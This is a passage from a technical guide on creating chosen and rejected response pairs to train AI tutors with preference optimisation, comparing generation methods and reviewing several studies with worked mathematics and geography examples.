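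For a tutor, the opposed instructions can each name a teaching behaviour. In the fuel tank example, one instruction could be to ask a single question about the step that went wrong, and the other to give a complete worked solution. The resulting pair would be close to one a teacher might write. If the instruction is only to "be a bad tutor", the model chooses the fault and may be rude or write nonsense, which the tutor being trained would hardly ever do.

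### Making a good response worse

With opposed instructions, the model writes each response without seeing the other, so they can differ in many ways besides the intended one. Editing one response to produce the other keeps more of the text the same. *RMBoost* (Shen et al., 2024) describes a general method, developed for training reward models. A model writes one response, and the developer decides whether the second should be better or worse, which sets the preference label before the second response is written. A model then writes the second response from a prompt that contains the first response, the developer's decision and a list of quality aspects, such as relevance or completeness.

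Prompting a model to edit a good response gives the developer direct control over the fault. Petukhova and colleagues made their mathematics pairs this way. Suppose the good response to the pupil with the fuel tank praises the equation, then asks which side gets the +96. The editing prompt could ask for a version that no longer locates the mistake but keeps the praise, the length and the question. A suitable edit would praise the equation and ask the pupil to check each step of the algebra. The pair then differs mainly in whether the tutor points to the mistake.

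Some useful faults depend on when the tutor says something. *EULER* (Bonino, Sanmartino and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of conversations with novice programmers to which Kumar and Lan had already added four kinds of bad question written by a language model. An irrelevant question leads the student away from the bug, and a direct one reveals it. A premature question suggests code changes before the student has found the problem, and a repeated question asks something the tutor has already asked. Premature and repeated questions could be good at another point in the conversation. The model writes these questions from scratch instead of editing a good one, but the developer still chooses the fault.

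Sonkar and colleagues also created pairs in which the flawed response gives the solution too early. In CLASS, the tutor should give the solution only after hints have failed. At the first point where the tutor offered a hint, the researchers had GPT-4 write a reply that gives the solution instead. They used these pairs to measure how strongly models favour direct answers, not for training. The hint is the preferred response because it should come before the solution, so nobody has to judge which message reads better.

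An editing model can change too little or too much. If the prompt asks for a vaguer question and the edit still mentions the 96, that number may be enough for the pupil to find the mistake, and the "worse" response still works. If the model drops the praise along with the hint, the triple also trains the tutor on the difference in praise. A check for the named fault would catch an edit that changed too little, but noticing the missing praise requires comparing the two texts.

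### Making a weak response better

The editing can also go in the opposite direction. A model writes an answer, which becomes the rejected response, and the same model or a stronger one revises it to produce the chosen response. CLAIR, for example, has a stronger model make small revisions to the answers of the model being trained. If the tutor wrote the original, the rejected response contains a mistake the tutor actually makes, and the revision shows what to do instead.

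Asking a model to revise its own response works only if the revision is better than the original. Wang and colleagues had Yi-34B-Chat answer a query, then asked it to improve the response. GPT-4 preferred the revision in 55.5% of pairs and PairRM in 50.5%, which is about chance. This made revision the least reliable of the six methods, though GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the original in the remaining pairs.

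Wang and colleagues read the pairs and found that many of the misjudged revisions were too long and detailed. The first answer was often already good, so when asked to improve it, the model mostly added more. Training on these pairs alone still made the model less harmful, though not much more helpful, and adding them to pairs from the other methods also improved it.

Extra detail can do more damage in tutoring. Suppose the first reply asks the pupil with the fuel tank where the +96 belongs. If the prompt asks for a more helpful version, the model may well add the corrected equation. The developer would then mark the better reply as rejected and the one that gives away the step as chosen. To avoid this, the developer needs to start from a reply with a known fault and name that fault in the revision prompt.

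### Sampling, scoring and pairing

Developers who don't want to rely on an instruction working can score the responses instead. They usually collect several candidates for each situation, score them, and pair higher-scoring candidates with lower-scoring ones.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used this procedure to train a mathematics tutor. Their data came from MathDial, a set of conversations that each begin with a pupil's incorrect solution. Crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the pupils.

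One study collected four candidate responses at each tutor turn. The first was the human tutor's own message, and GPT-4o wrote the second from a prompt that included the scoring criteria. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the other two with only a general instruction to act as a maths tutor. GPT-4o's replies usually followed good teaching practice, while the smallest model mainly supplied bad examples. The human messages were often short, which in many cases made them better at getting a correct answer from the pupil.

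Each candidate's score combines two numbers between 0 and 1:

s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the probability that the pupil's next reply will be correct, as predicted from the dialogue by LLMKT, a language model trained for this task, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching. GPT-4o first assesses whether the tutor's reply is accurate, helps the pupil progress, identifies the mistake, offers a hint, withholds the answer and encourages the pupil. It then gives an overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale. λ sets the balance between y and r, and the researchers normally used 0.5.

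Two candidates become a pair only if their scores differ by more than a threshold, ε = 0.1. This discards pairs where the difference could easily be noise. The researchers got 9,662 training pairs from about 3,080 tutor turns, or roughly three of the six possible pairs per turn.

One of their test dialogues shows how the score works. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The pupil has forgotten the cost and thinks the profit on a dozen is $60. Scarlatos and colleagues don't specify how they rescale the rating, so the figures below are the rating divided by 10.

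| Reply | y | Rating | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor: it isn't $60, because she had to buy them; try again | 0.33 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4o: works out the profit on half a dozen, then asks for the total profit | 0.59 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.795 |
| Trained tutor: asks what half a dozen cost, as $50 divided by 2 | 0.84 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.920 |

GPT-4o's reply scores 0.43 higher than the human tutor's, so in training GPT-4o's reply would be chosen and the human tutor's rejected. Scores of 0.795 and 0.72 would be too close to form a pair.

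The example also shows a weakness in each part of the score. GPT-4o's reply gets full marks for teaching even though it does half the calculation for the pupil. The trained tutor's reply gets a high y because dividing 50 by 2 is easy, but a correct answer would not show that the pupil understands profit. The teaching rating is partly meant to discourage overly simple questions. According to Scarlatos and colleagues, the tutor sometimes asks only for simple arithmetic, but its questions typically require more.

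They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then applied DPO.

| Tutor | Predicted correctness of the pupil's next reply | Teaching rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors in MathDial | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The 8-billion-parameter model thus matched GPT-4o on the rating and was well ahead on predicted correctness. But both measures were also training targets, so the results mainly confirm that DPO optimized them. LLMKT is a fairly good predictor, which ranks a correct and an incorrect pupil reply in the right order about 76% of the time. The tutor could have learned to exploit its errors. And since GPT-3.5 played the pupils in MathDial, a high score means that a simulated pupil would probably answer correctly. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real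 students their most significant limitation.

They also tested five values of λ from 0 to 1. As expected, a higher λ generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the teaching rating, with a good compromise between 0.5 and 0.75. But raising λ from 0.75 to 1 did not increase predicted correctness further, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 made the teaching rating worse even though that rating was then the only target, so each signal seems to help the other a little.

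The trained tutor also did best in a small human evaluation, in which two university students compared replies at 50 points in ten dialogues. When they ranked the replies by how likely the pupil was to answer correctly, the trained tutor had the best average rank (1.75, where 1 is best, against 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for the human tutors). It also had the highest average teaching rating, 8.55 against 8.07 for GPT-4o. The differences were statistically significant, but the two students hardly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.06 between their rankings and 0.15 between their ratings. With so few raters and so little agreement, the result only weakly supports the automatic scores.

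### Candidates from a single model

Scarlatos and colleagues drew their candidates from different sources, so their pairs partly compared a strong model with a weak one. Bonino and colleagues sampled all their candidates from the model they wanted to train, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. They prompted it to act as a Socratic tutor, who leads students to an answer by asking questions. It wrote five replies to each conversation, GPT-4o scored them, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Phi-3-Mini was therefore fairly likely to write either response, and neither had another model's style.

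GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to whether it asked a question, stayed on topic, was helpful and avoided giving away the answer. On 100 samples, its scores correlated well with those of two human annotators (0.78). With only 500 to 650 training pairs per dataset, the best of the trained tutors averaged at least 0.99 on all three test sets. However, the same judge and criteria also produced the training labels, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room to tell good tutors apart.

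One obvious fault was that the tutor never stopped asking questions. In one conversation, a student asked how Einstein contributed to the discovery of quasars and then gave a reasonable answer about general relativity, but the tutor responded with another question. Bonino and colleagues attribute this to DPO, which trained the model on single turns rather than whole conversations.

The scoring may also have contributed. The judge was instructed to mark down any reply without a question mark, so a reply that confirms the student's answer and ends the conversation can score at most 0.75, while one that adds a needless question can score 1. The pairs would then favour another question even when the student has finished.

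Responses sampled from one model may also be too similar. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this method, in which Yi-34B-Chat answered each query twice under the same prompt and then scored its own answers. After DPO on those pairs, a model picked the better response in only 53.2% of a separate set of pairs with known labels, compared with 62.3% for RLCD pairs and 70.3% for the combined pairs from all six methods. They think the two answers were so similar that the labels were close to random. Taking the best and worst of five replies, as Bonino and colleagues did, should widen the gap, but it produces a pair even when all five are good. A threshold like the one Scarlatos and colleagues used would exclude such cases.

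### Teaching assistants as judges

People can replace the judge model, especially if they already have to read the responses. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech collected preferences while teaching assistants marked assignments in two runs of a university probability course, each with about 300 students. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant saw two AI-written pieces of feedback and could pick one, edit one or write something new. The software did not affect the grade.

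One draft came from Llama 3.1 8B and the other from GPT-4o. When a teaching assistant picked one, that gave one pair, with the other draft as the rejected response. When the assistant edited a draft or wrote a new text, that gave two pairs, with the assistant's version chosen over each draft. An edited draft is a weak response that a person improved. After each assignment, Woodrow and colleagues trained Llama on the new pairs (1,408 on average) and used the updated model for the next assignment.

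In a blind comparison, ten current and former members of the course staff preferred feedback from the DPO model in 56.8% of cases and from GPT-4o in 40.2%, and found neither suitable for students in the remaining 3%. They described the DPO model's feedback as more specific and encouraging, but sometimes wordy or awkward. Automatic scoring by GPT-4o was more mixed. The DPO model's feedback was correct more often than GPT-4o's (0.93 against 0.86), but suggested an improvement less often (0.16 against 0.23). The assistants' own feedback suggested improvements most often (0.32), so training on their preferences had not taught the model to do this as often as they did. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether students learned more.

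These labels come from people who know the course, but a model trained on them could learn to imitate the staff's style as well as their teaching. On the four assignments with reliable data, the assistants wrote their own feedback for 49% to 71% of answers. Each of those texts counts twice, so roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the pairs compare human writing with an AI draft. A rejected draft was also not necessarily bad, since the assistant may simply have preferred different wording.

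### Comparing the five routes

A developer can combine these routes. For example, scoring can be used to check pairs produced by any of the others, though this requires extra calls to a judge. The percentages in the table are how often GPT-4 preferred the chosen response in Wang and colleagues' test on general assistant prompts. No comparable figures exist for all five routes in tutoring, so the other entries are estimates from the evidence above.

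| Route | Cost | Control over the fault | Reliability of the label | Unwanted differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model and weak model | Low: one reply from each | Low: the weak model makes its own mistakes | Fairly good with a large gap in ability (84–88%) | Many: length, layout and style of two models |
| One model, opposed instructions | Low: two replies | Medium: depends on how exactly the instructions name the fault | Varies with the prompt (75.5–91.5%) | Some: length, tone, exaggerated badness |
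| Good response made worse | Low to medium: one reply, one edit and preferably a check | High: the prompt names the fault | Good if the edit succeeds | Few, if the edit changes nothing else |
| Weak response made better | Low to medium with a model as editor, high with a person | Medium: depends on the fault in the first reply | Poor with a general request to improve (55.5%), probably better with a named fault | Some: revisions tend to be longer |
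| Sampling, scoring and pairing | High: several replies and a score for each | Low to medium: scoring selects among the faults that occur | Depends on the judge and on the gap between scores | Few with one source, many with several, plus anything the judge favours |

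## What makes a rejected teaching response plausible yet flawed

A plausible rejected response is one that a competent model might give and a hasty reader might accept, but that has a definite fault. A developer who edits a good response still has to decide which fault to introduce and how to tell whether the edit has worked. Five tests help with both decisions:

- The response has one fault that the developer can name.
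- The fault matters at this point in this conversation.
- Everything else matches the chosen response in tone, length and fluency.
- The model in training might produce the response.
- An expert would still call it worse than the chosen response.

The list combines rules that several research groups followed with problems that they discovered afterwards.

### How a response can fail each test

The pupil with the fuel tank has written 7x − 96 = 4x + 96, where the left side should be 7x. Suppose the tutor replies that this is wrong, that x is 40, and that the pupil should revise fractions. The tutor is curt, gives a false answer and blames the wrong topic. Training would make such a reply less likely, but the developer couldn't tell which of these faults the model had learned to avoid. Rejected responses from weak models are prone to combining faults in this way. The small models in *AFRILANGTUTOR*,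 for example, wrote replies that could be incorrect, misleading or outside the scope of the lesson.

A fault can also be real but unimportant in the conversation. A tutor who restates 7/8x − 12 = 1/2x before asking about the next step has revealed an equation, but one the pupil had already written. If the developer rejects this reply for revealing too much, the model may learn to avoid mentioning the pupil's own work. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark about students with challenging behaviour, pairs an effective action with an ineffective one and has a rule to keep both relevant to the conversation. When the question is how to reply right now, both must be things a tutor could do right now. Its instructions also favour actions that a tutor would consider after what has just happened.

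"Nice work!" ignores the pupil's mistake, which is a specific and important flaw. But it is also only two words long, while a good reply to this pupil would be one or two full sentences. A model trained on this pair could learn to write longer replies without learning to notice mistakes.

Now suppose the tutor tells the pupil that 7/8 is less than 1/2 and asks them to redo the equation with that in mind. The reply has a normal length and tone but one serious fault, and any expert would reject it. However, a current model would rarely write it, so the triple would teach the tutor to avoid a mistake it rarely makes.

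One way to get realistic mistakes is to sample responses from the model being trained. *Q-Reflector* (2026) does this outside tutoring, for a model that judges actions in a graphical interface from before-and-after screenshots. The model writes five responses to each example. Those with the right verdict can become chosen responses and those with the wrong verdict rejected ones, provided that both are complete and follow the same format. The 880 training examples yielded 559 pairs, so at least 321 examples yielded none. Some had disputed labels, and others lacked either a usable right answer or a usable wrong one among the five responses. The method judges correctness only by the verdict, so a chosen response may still contain a bad explanation. That would be a serious gap for a tutor, whose replies are mostly explanation.

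Finally, an expert should agree with the label. A rubric may not settle this, as Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) found in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* when they compared a weighted score with human choices. In one dialogue, the tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the pupil answers 99. One reply reminds the pupil to multiply before adding, and another says "Great try! What was your first step?" The reminder scored 4.55 and the question 3.30, mainly because the question doesn't locate the mistake. But the human annotators preferred the question because it guided the pupil without taking over the work.

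The arithmetic supports the annotators, because a pupil who added first would get 6 × 11 = 66, not 99. The wrong answer must have another cause, which the tutor can't know without asking. A developer who labelled the pair by score would have trained the model to prefer a confident diagnosis that doesn't fit the pupil's answer.

### How GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 wrote the mathematics pairs

Petukhova and colleagues produced the most detailed example of degraded responses in tutoring. They started from two datasets of mathematical problems, MR-GSM8K and PRM800K. Both contain step-by-step solutions written by language models, and the wrong steps were already known. From PRM800K, they kept only the easier algebra, pre-algebra and number theory problems. They turned each problem into a short conversation in which the tutor sets the task and the pupil replies with one of the model-written solutions.

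This gave 5,878 conversations with a mistake. GPT-4.1 edited GPT-5's response to each one five times, once for each criterion (factuality, mistake identification, targetedness, revealing the answer, and clarity), which produced 29,390 pairs. The researchers used the weaker model because they thought editing didn't need the same ability.

The researchers gave GPT-5 the problem, the correct solution, the pupil's solution, the step that went wrong and the reason, so it did not have to find the mistake itself. They limited the response to two sentences and required a gentle tone and a question that lets the pupil check the work. They also explained the five criteria with pairs of better and worse replies from tutoring conversations.

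One reply appears twice in those examples, as the better reply under factuality and the worse one under clarity. In it, the tutor asks how many thank-you cards a teacher received if a third of them contained gift cards. This is better than a reply with false arithmetic but worse than one that first connects the question to the pupil's own result of five gift cards. "Rejected" therefore means worse than a particular alternative, even if the same response would be preferred in another pair.

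The editing prompt for GPT-4.1 is short. The researchers adapted its structure from RMBoost and don't justify every line, so this table gives likely purposes.

| Instruction or information | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Act as an expert tutor who teaches another tutor how not to respond | To give the model a reason to write a bad reply, and to keep the fault within teaching |
| Change only the named criterion | To keep the pair to one fault |
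| The problem, both solutions, the wrong step and the reason | To show what the good response hints at, so that the model can remove the hint, contradict it or finish the solution |
| The good response | To provide the text for editing |
| Revise as little as possible and keep the original wording | To keep tone, length and fluency the same |
| Make the reply clearly fail the criterion | To make the label reliable |

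The last two instructions conflict. A very small edit may leave the response almost as good as before, while making it clearly fail may require a complete rewrite. Both problems occurred in the fuel tank example.

The prompt also contains nothing about the model that will learn from the pairs, so GPT-4.1 gets the criterion to violate but no information on how this tutor tends to violate it.

### The six responses to the fuel tank problem

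The pupil should have added 12 to both sides to get 7/8x = 1/2x + 12, then multiplied by 8 to get 7x = 4x + 96. But the pupil did both steps at once, kept the −96 on the left and got 64 gallons instead of 32.

| Version | What the tutor says |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Praises the setup, asks for the exact equation after adding 12 to both sides, then asks which side gets the +96 after multiplying by 8 |
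| Factuality | Praises the setup, presents 7x − 96 = 4x + 96 as correct and confirms the answer of 64 |
| Mistake identification | "Nice work! That's a clever approach." |
| Targetedness | Praises the setup and reminds the pupil to combine like terms carefully and isolate x |
| Revealing the answer | Praises the setup, gives 7x = 4x + 96 and 3x = 96, and says that the tank holds 32 gallons |
| Clarity | Praises the setup, asks what the pupil gets after adding 12 to both sides, then asks what happens after multiplying by 8 |

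The chosen response directs the pupil to a line they skipped. When the pupil writes 7/8x = 1/2x + 12, nothing is subtracted on the left any more, so the −96 in the next line has no source. The question about the +96 is less helpful than it looks, because the pupil has already put +96 on the correct side and the mistake was leaving −96 on the other. A pupil could correctly answer "the right side" and still not see what went wrong.

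In the factuality version, the tutor confirms a wrong answer, 64, which is about the most harmful thing a tutor can do here. But the edit introduces more than one fault, because the tutor also fails to identify the mistake and no longer asks a question. Real tutoring models do confirm wrong answers. In another of the paper's examples, Max has eight children, and six of them have eight children each. The pupil subtracts 1 and calculates 6 × 7. TutorRL-7B, a model that other researchers had trained for tutoring, told the pupil that this step was correct.

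The bare praise is the easiest of the five to spot. It has 6 words and the chosen response has 27, and GPT-4.1 kept none of the original wording despite the instruction. It contains no hint, question or next step, and no sign that something is wrong. A hasty reader might accept it if the pupil had been right, but a reader who compares it with the chosen response can reject it with hardly any thought about the algebra.

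The reminder about like terms is more plausible because it's true and sounds like something a teacher would say. Its fault is that it would suit almost any linear equation. The pupil believes they already combined like terms carefully, so the reminder gives them no reason to look at the step that went wrong. The edit also removed the question, though the named fault didn't require removing it. A closer match would ask the pupil how they combined like terms and isolated x. Both responses would then contain a question, and they would differ mainly in whether the question concerns this pupil's mistake.

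The full solution is tempting. Its math is right, though the tutor jumps straight to the multiplied equation, and it corrects the mistake in a friendly tone at about the same length as the chosen response. Strong models also tend to write this kind of response, including GPT-5 when its prompt lacks the two-sentence limit and the advice on hints. Of the five versions, this one probably passes the tests best. An expert would reject it here because the pupil made one slip and could probably fix it after one question.

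The clarity version keeps the most useful part of the chosen response, the question about what the pupil gets after adding 12. It drops the mention of the +96, which was the weaker hint. Petukhova and colleagues call this version slightly less clear but still appropriate. When they read through their data, they found that many of the clarity edits were just paraphrases.

They therefore multiplied the loss on clarity pairs by 0.5 and left the other criteria at 1. Clarity's share of the total weight fell from 20% to 0.5/4.5, or about 11%. This only reduces the problem, because a pair that marks an equally good reply as rejected still trains the model in an arbitrary direction. Clarity's actual share may also grow during training, since DPO gives more weight to pairs the model hasn't yet separated. It would be safer to leave the clarity pairs out, or to keep only those where a reader could point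 to the confusing phrase.

### Copied numbers

A fifth of the pairs contained a factual error, yet this round of DPO hardly improved the tutor's accuracy. GPT-5 judged 59.7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses factually sound after SFT and 60.1% after DPO, even with the correct solution in the prompt.

The researchers read the responses and saw that the tutor often copied a wrong number from the problem or the pupil's solution. The factual fault in the fuel tank example is different, because there the tutor endorses a wrong answer. If the other factuality edits were like this one, the pairs were training the tutor against one kind of false statement while it kept making another.

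Petukhova and colleagues then created 20,000 more pairs automatically by altering the numbers in good responses. In the fuel tank example, the rejected version might ask which side gets the +69. This edit changes only one thing and imitates a mistake the researchers had seen the tutor make. After they repeated DPO with the extra pairs, factual soundness rose to 70.1%. For pupils who had made a mistake, it rose from 42.6% to 57.0%.

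GPT-5 also sorted the factual errors by type, which makes it possible to estimate where the improvement came from. Each figure in the table is one type's share of the errors multiplied by the overall error rate.

| Type of error | Share of all responses before the extra pairs | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| False details about the problem | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| False details about the pupil's solution | 9.3% | 6.4% |
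| Incorrect feedback or mathematics | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| Other | 2.0% | 2.2% |

More than half of the improvement came from fewer false details about the problem, and most of the rest came from fewer false details about the pupil's work. Incorrect feedback, which rejected responses with altered numbers imitate less directly, changed much less. This pattern would be expected if the tutor had learned to copy numbers accurately. However, the second run also had about 68% more pairs in total, and GPT-5 was the only judge, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of matching the fault to the model.

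### What human raters made of the trained tutor

Ten annotators, all professors or graduate students in language technology, compared responses from four models in 35 dialogues. They made 105 comparisons, about 35 for each pair of models.

| Comparison | First model preferred |
|---|---|
| SFT model against untrained model | 67.6% |
| DPO model against SFT model | 35.3% |
| DPO model against GPT-5 | 54.3% |

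The 35.3% is about 12 of 34 comparisons. The other 22 include both ties and wins for the SFT model, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether the DPO model won more often than it lost. It does show that the DPO model was clearly preferred in only a minority of comparisons, even though this version had the 20,000 extra pairs and its responses were factually sound more often (70.1% against 59.7%).

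When annotators did prefer the DPO model to the SFT model, they usually considered the SFT response factually wrong, less clear or less helpful. For example, in a dialogue about Max's grandchildren, the SFT model asks what the pupil knows about how many children Max has. The DPO model quotes the pupil's remark about subtracting one and asks why they did that. Both replies are short, polite questions, but only the DPO model asks about the mistake. The SFT reply would make a good rejected response for another round of training because the tutor model generated it.

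The comparison with GPT-5 is the more encouraging one for an 8-billion-parameter model. Annotators who rejected GPT-5's response most often did so because it revealed the final answer or left the pupil too little of the reasoning to do. These faults are similar to those in the pairs where the rejected response gives a full solution. But GPT-5 was only prompted for this task, not trained for it, and the 54.3% is only 19 of 35 comparisons.

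### Which faults people agree on

Before building these pairs, two of the same researchers, Petukhova and Kochmar, had four annotators compare tutoring responses and discuss their reasons, to find out which faults matter most to people. The group ranked factual accuracy first, followed by identifying and locating the mistake, guiding the pupil step by step, and addressing the core misconception. Not revealing the final answer came fifth and clarity last. The annotators also agreed that giving the solution is preferable when the conversation shows that hints have not worked.

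Clarity's low rank is consistent with the problems in the clarity pairs. Revealing the answer ranked fifth, which is more surprising because so much of the tutoring literature concerns it. That ranking may be reasonable for a single reply, since a false statement does more immediate harm than a correct solution. It also reflects the judgments of four people with degrees in computing, and the researchers acknowledge that teachers or pupils might rank the faults differently.

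Annotators agreed less when the responses were close in quality. Their agreement was 1.0 (complete, on a scale where 0 is chance) on pairs with clearly different rubric scores, but 0.62 on pairs with similar or equal scores. Some disagreement among experts over the labels is therefore normal when rejected responses are plausible.

Deliberate edits can still produce reliable labels. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 made good responses worse on one aspect at a time and improved weak ones. Two annotators then checked about 125 pairs each and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. The sample included pairs with obviously poor responses, which are easier to judge.

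When the researchers paired every false or poor response with every better one, they got 52,540 of those obvious pairs, which would have been 83% of the total. They kept a random 854 so that such pairs would not dominate the training.

The researchers used the data to train reward models rather than a tutor. The most useful additions were pairs in which an edited response located the mistake better or addressed the misconception more directly. Adding either group raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's agreement with human choices from 68% to 74% of test pairs. Two larger models hardly changed, so this is modest evidence that it is worth writing pairs that differ in how the reply treats the mistake.

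### Faults that depend on earlier turns

The fuel tank conversation has only two turns, so the tutor has had no chance to repeat itself or move too fast. *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* (Ashok Kumar and Lan, 2024) creates rejected questions for longer conversations, and their faults often depend on earlier turns. It uses dialogues in which an instructor asks questions to help a novice programmer find a bug. The dataset has 38 programming problems and more than 1,900 turns, with several good questions for each instructor turn.

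In one dialogue, a student has to write a function that returns the k largest numbers in a list. The student's code finds the largest number and then tries to remove it with the command pop, but pop takes an item's position, not its value. Given the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the code finds 5 and tries to remove the item at position 5. Positions start at 0, so the last one is 4 and the program crashes. The fix is to use remove instead of pop. The student has just said that the problem seems to be with pop and its indexing.

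For each of the four kinds of bad question that Bonino and colleagues later reused, GPT-4 first generated an explanation of why the question would be bad, and then the question itself.

| Kind | Question in this dialogue |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | What happens with an empty list? |
| Repeated | Do you know what might be the issue? |
| Direct | Is pop really the right way to remove the largest number? |
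| Premature | Have you considered remove instead of pop? |

A rejected response can have the same wording as a good one, as the repeated question shows. The instructor first asked it one turn earlier, when it was a sensible way to begin. The student has since answered it, so asking again would suggest that the instructor wasn't listening. A model can only learn to tell the good use of the question from the bad one by using the rest of the conversation.

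The premature question is also a strong rejected response. It sounds like a gentle suggestion, but a student who follows it can fix the program without learning what `pop` does.

The direct question is less clearly flawed. Ashok Kumar and Lan object that it reveals the problematic command, but the student has already named that command. One of the good questions for the same turn asks the student to look up pop in the documentation. The rejected question goes further by implying that pop is the wrong choice, but some experts might consider it a fair next step. It would have been much more clearly flawed one turn earlier, before the student mentioned pop.

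Asking for a bad question did not always produce one. Ashok Kumar and Lan had GPT-4 sort the generated questions into the four kinds, plus "good" and "incorrect" (unrelated to the problem). GPT-4 classified 27% as good and 1% as incorrect. The researchers discarded both groups because the good questions weren't flawed and the incorrect ones were too easy to recognise. Without this check, questions that GPT-4 considered good would have entered training as rejected responses.

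The check could leave a flawed question with the wrong label. If GPT-4 wrote a question as premature and later classified it as irrelevant, the question could stay in the data because it still belonged to one of the bad categories. This is harmless if the developer only wants flawed questions.

The final dataset had 2,500 pairs, with human-written questions as the chosen responses. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model on it and compared the model's questions with the instructors' own. When the model wrote one question per turn, a score for similar meaning rose from 36.8 after SFT to 40.3 after DPO, while a score for overlapping wording stayed at about 17. With five questions per turn, both scores rose by about one point. Neither score measures how many questions were bad, and the researchers did no systematic human evaluation. In one example they read closely, four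 of the SFT model's five questions were direct, irrelevant or repeated, while most of the DPO model's were good.

### A procedure for writing a triple

The following steps are a suggestion based on these studies. No experiment has tested them as a whole.

1. Write down the situation, including every earlier turn, the correct answer, the step where the pupil went wrong and the reason if it is known. Both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had this information for the mathematics pairs.
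2. Sample several replies from the tutor after SFT and read them. Note the faults that recur.
3. Choose one of these faults and describe it in a sentence that mentions this pupil. "Asks about like terms when the pupil forgot to cancel the −12" is more useful than "not targeted".
4. Write the chosen response, or have a strong model write it, and ask someone who teaches the subject to approve it.
5. Edit the chosen response so that it has the fault. Keep the opening, the tone, the approximate length and the number of questions unless the fault itself requires a change. If the tutor's own faulty reply already matches the chosen response well enough, use that instead.
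6. Show both responses to an expert in random order, without labels. Keep the pair if the expert picks the chosen response and describes the intended fault. Rewrite or discard it if the expert prefers the other one, calls it a tie or objects to something else.
7. After training, read new replies from the tutor and return to step 3 with the faults that remain.

With thousands of pairs, an expert can only check a sample. Sampling each type of fault separately makes sense because one type can be unreliable while the others are fine, as happened with clarity. If many pairs of one type fail the check, the developer can rewrite the instruction for that type or drop the type.

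A judge model can remove obvious failures before the expert sees the pairs, but it is a weak substitute for the expert. Petukhova and Kochmar tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 337 pairs that people had compared. The models matched the human choice in 58% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, and combining all three raised this only to 67%. Newer models may do better, and many of these pairs were deliberately close in quality, but those are the pairs a developer most needs to check.

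### A worked example from geography

This triple is an illustration and does not come from a dataset. A tutor asks a pupil in England why it is warmer in July than in January. The pupil answers that the Earth is closer to the Sun in July.

The chosen response is "You're right that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes over the year. What season is it in Australia in July, and could distance explain that?"

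The rejected response is "You're right that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes over the year. How much closer is it in July, and could distance explain the extra warmth?"

The tutor wrongly assumes that the Earth is closer to the Sun in July. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, about 3% farther than in early January. A pupil who hears "how much closer" will reasonably conclude that the tutor agrees, so the question strengthens the misconception it seems to examine. A reader who checks only whether the tutor asks a question and withholds the answer would accept this response.

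The two responses begin with the same sentence, each contain one two-part question and differ in length by one word. The fault matters because it concerns the pupil's own mistake. Repeating a pupil's false premise resembles what TutorRL-7B did when it approved the 6 × 7, but the developer would still need to sample replies to this question to find out whether the model in training produces the same fault. A geography teacher who knows when the Earth is closest to the Sun should easily identify the worse response.

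Other faults would make weaker triples here. A reply that only praises the pupil's thinking is too easy to recognise as flawed. A reply that asks what else the pupil knows about the Earth's orbit is vaguer than the chosen response, but some teachers might like it as an opening question. A full explanation of the Earth's tilt would be a good rejected response, as long as it is about as short as the chosen one. But if the pupil then says that July is winter in Australia and can't think of any other cause, a good tutor may next explain the tilt briefly, and rejecting that explanation would be a mistake.

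## How close the rejected response should be to the chosen one

The two replies in the geography example are close in wording but clearly different in quality, so whether the pair counts as hard or easy depends on which of the two is compared. Several research groups have tested whether hard pairs make better training data than easy ones. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the groups measured hardness in different ways.

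### Three meanings of "hard"

A pair can be hard because the two responses have similar wording. Researchers measure this similarity by counting the words the responses share or the edits needed to turn one into the other.

A pair can also be hard to rank because the responses are similar in quality. This similarity is usually measured by the difference between the scores a judge model or reward model gives them.

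Finally, a pair can be hard because the model being trained is likely to write the rejected response, so training has to counter that tendency. The probability the model assigns to the rejected response measures this kind of difficulty.

These properties vary independently, as some possible rejected responses to the fuel tank problem show. The entries are estimates, not measurements.

| Rejected response | Similar wording? | Similar quality? | Likely for the model? |
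|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen question with +69 instead of +96 | Yes | No, it misleads the pupil | Fairly, since tutor models miscopy numbers |
| The chosen question, slightly reworded | Yes | Yes | Fairly, if the tutor already asks such questions |
| The full solution | No | No, at this point in the conversation | Very |
| A remark about football | No | No | Hardly at all |

We can therefore learn little from an experiment on one of these properties about the others. The advice to "use hard pairs" could mean using the altered number, the reworded question or the full solution, and only the reworded question is clearly a bad choice.

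### Plausible and implausible wrong answers

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) compares wrong answers of varying plausibility, using ARC, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. One question asks which substance is a compound, and the correct answer is table salt. The plausible wrong answer, salt water, was another option for the same question. An irrelevant answer ("reduce the energy requirements") came from a different ARC question, and an unrelated one ("is playing the piano") came from a different test.

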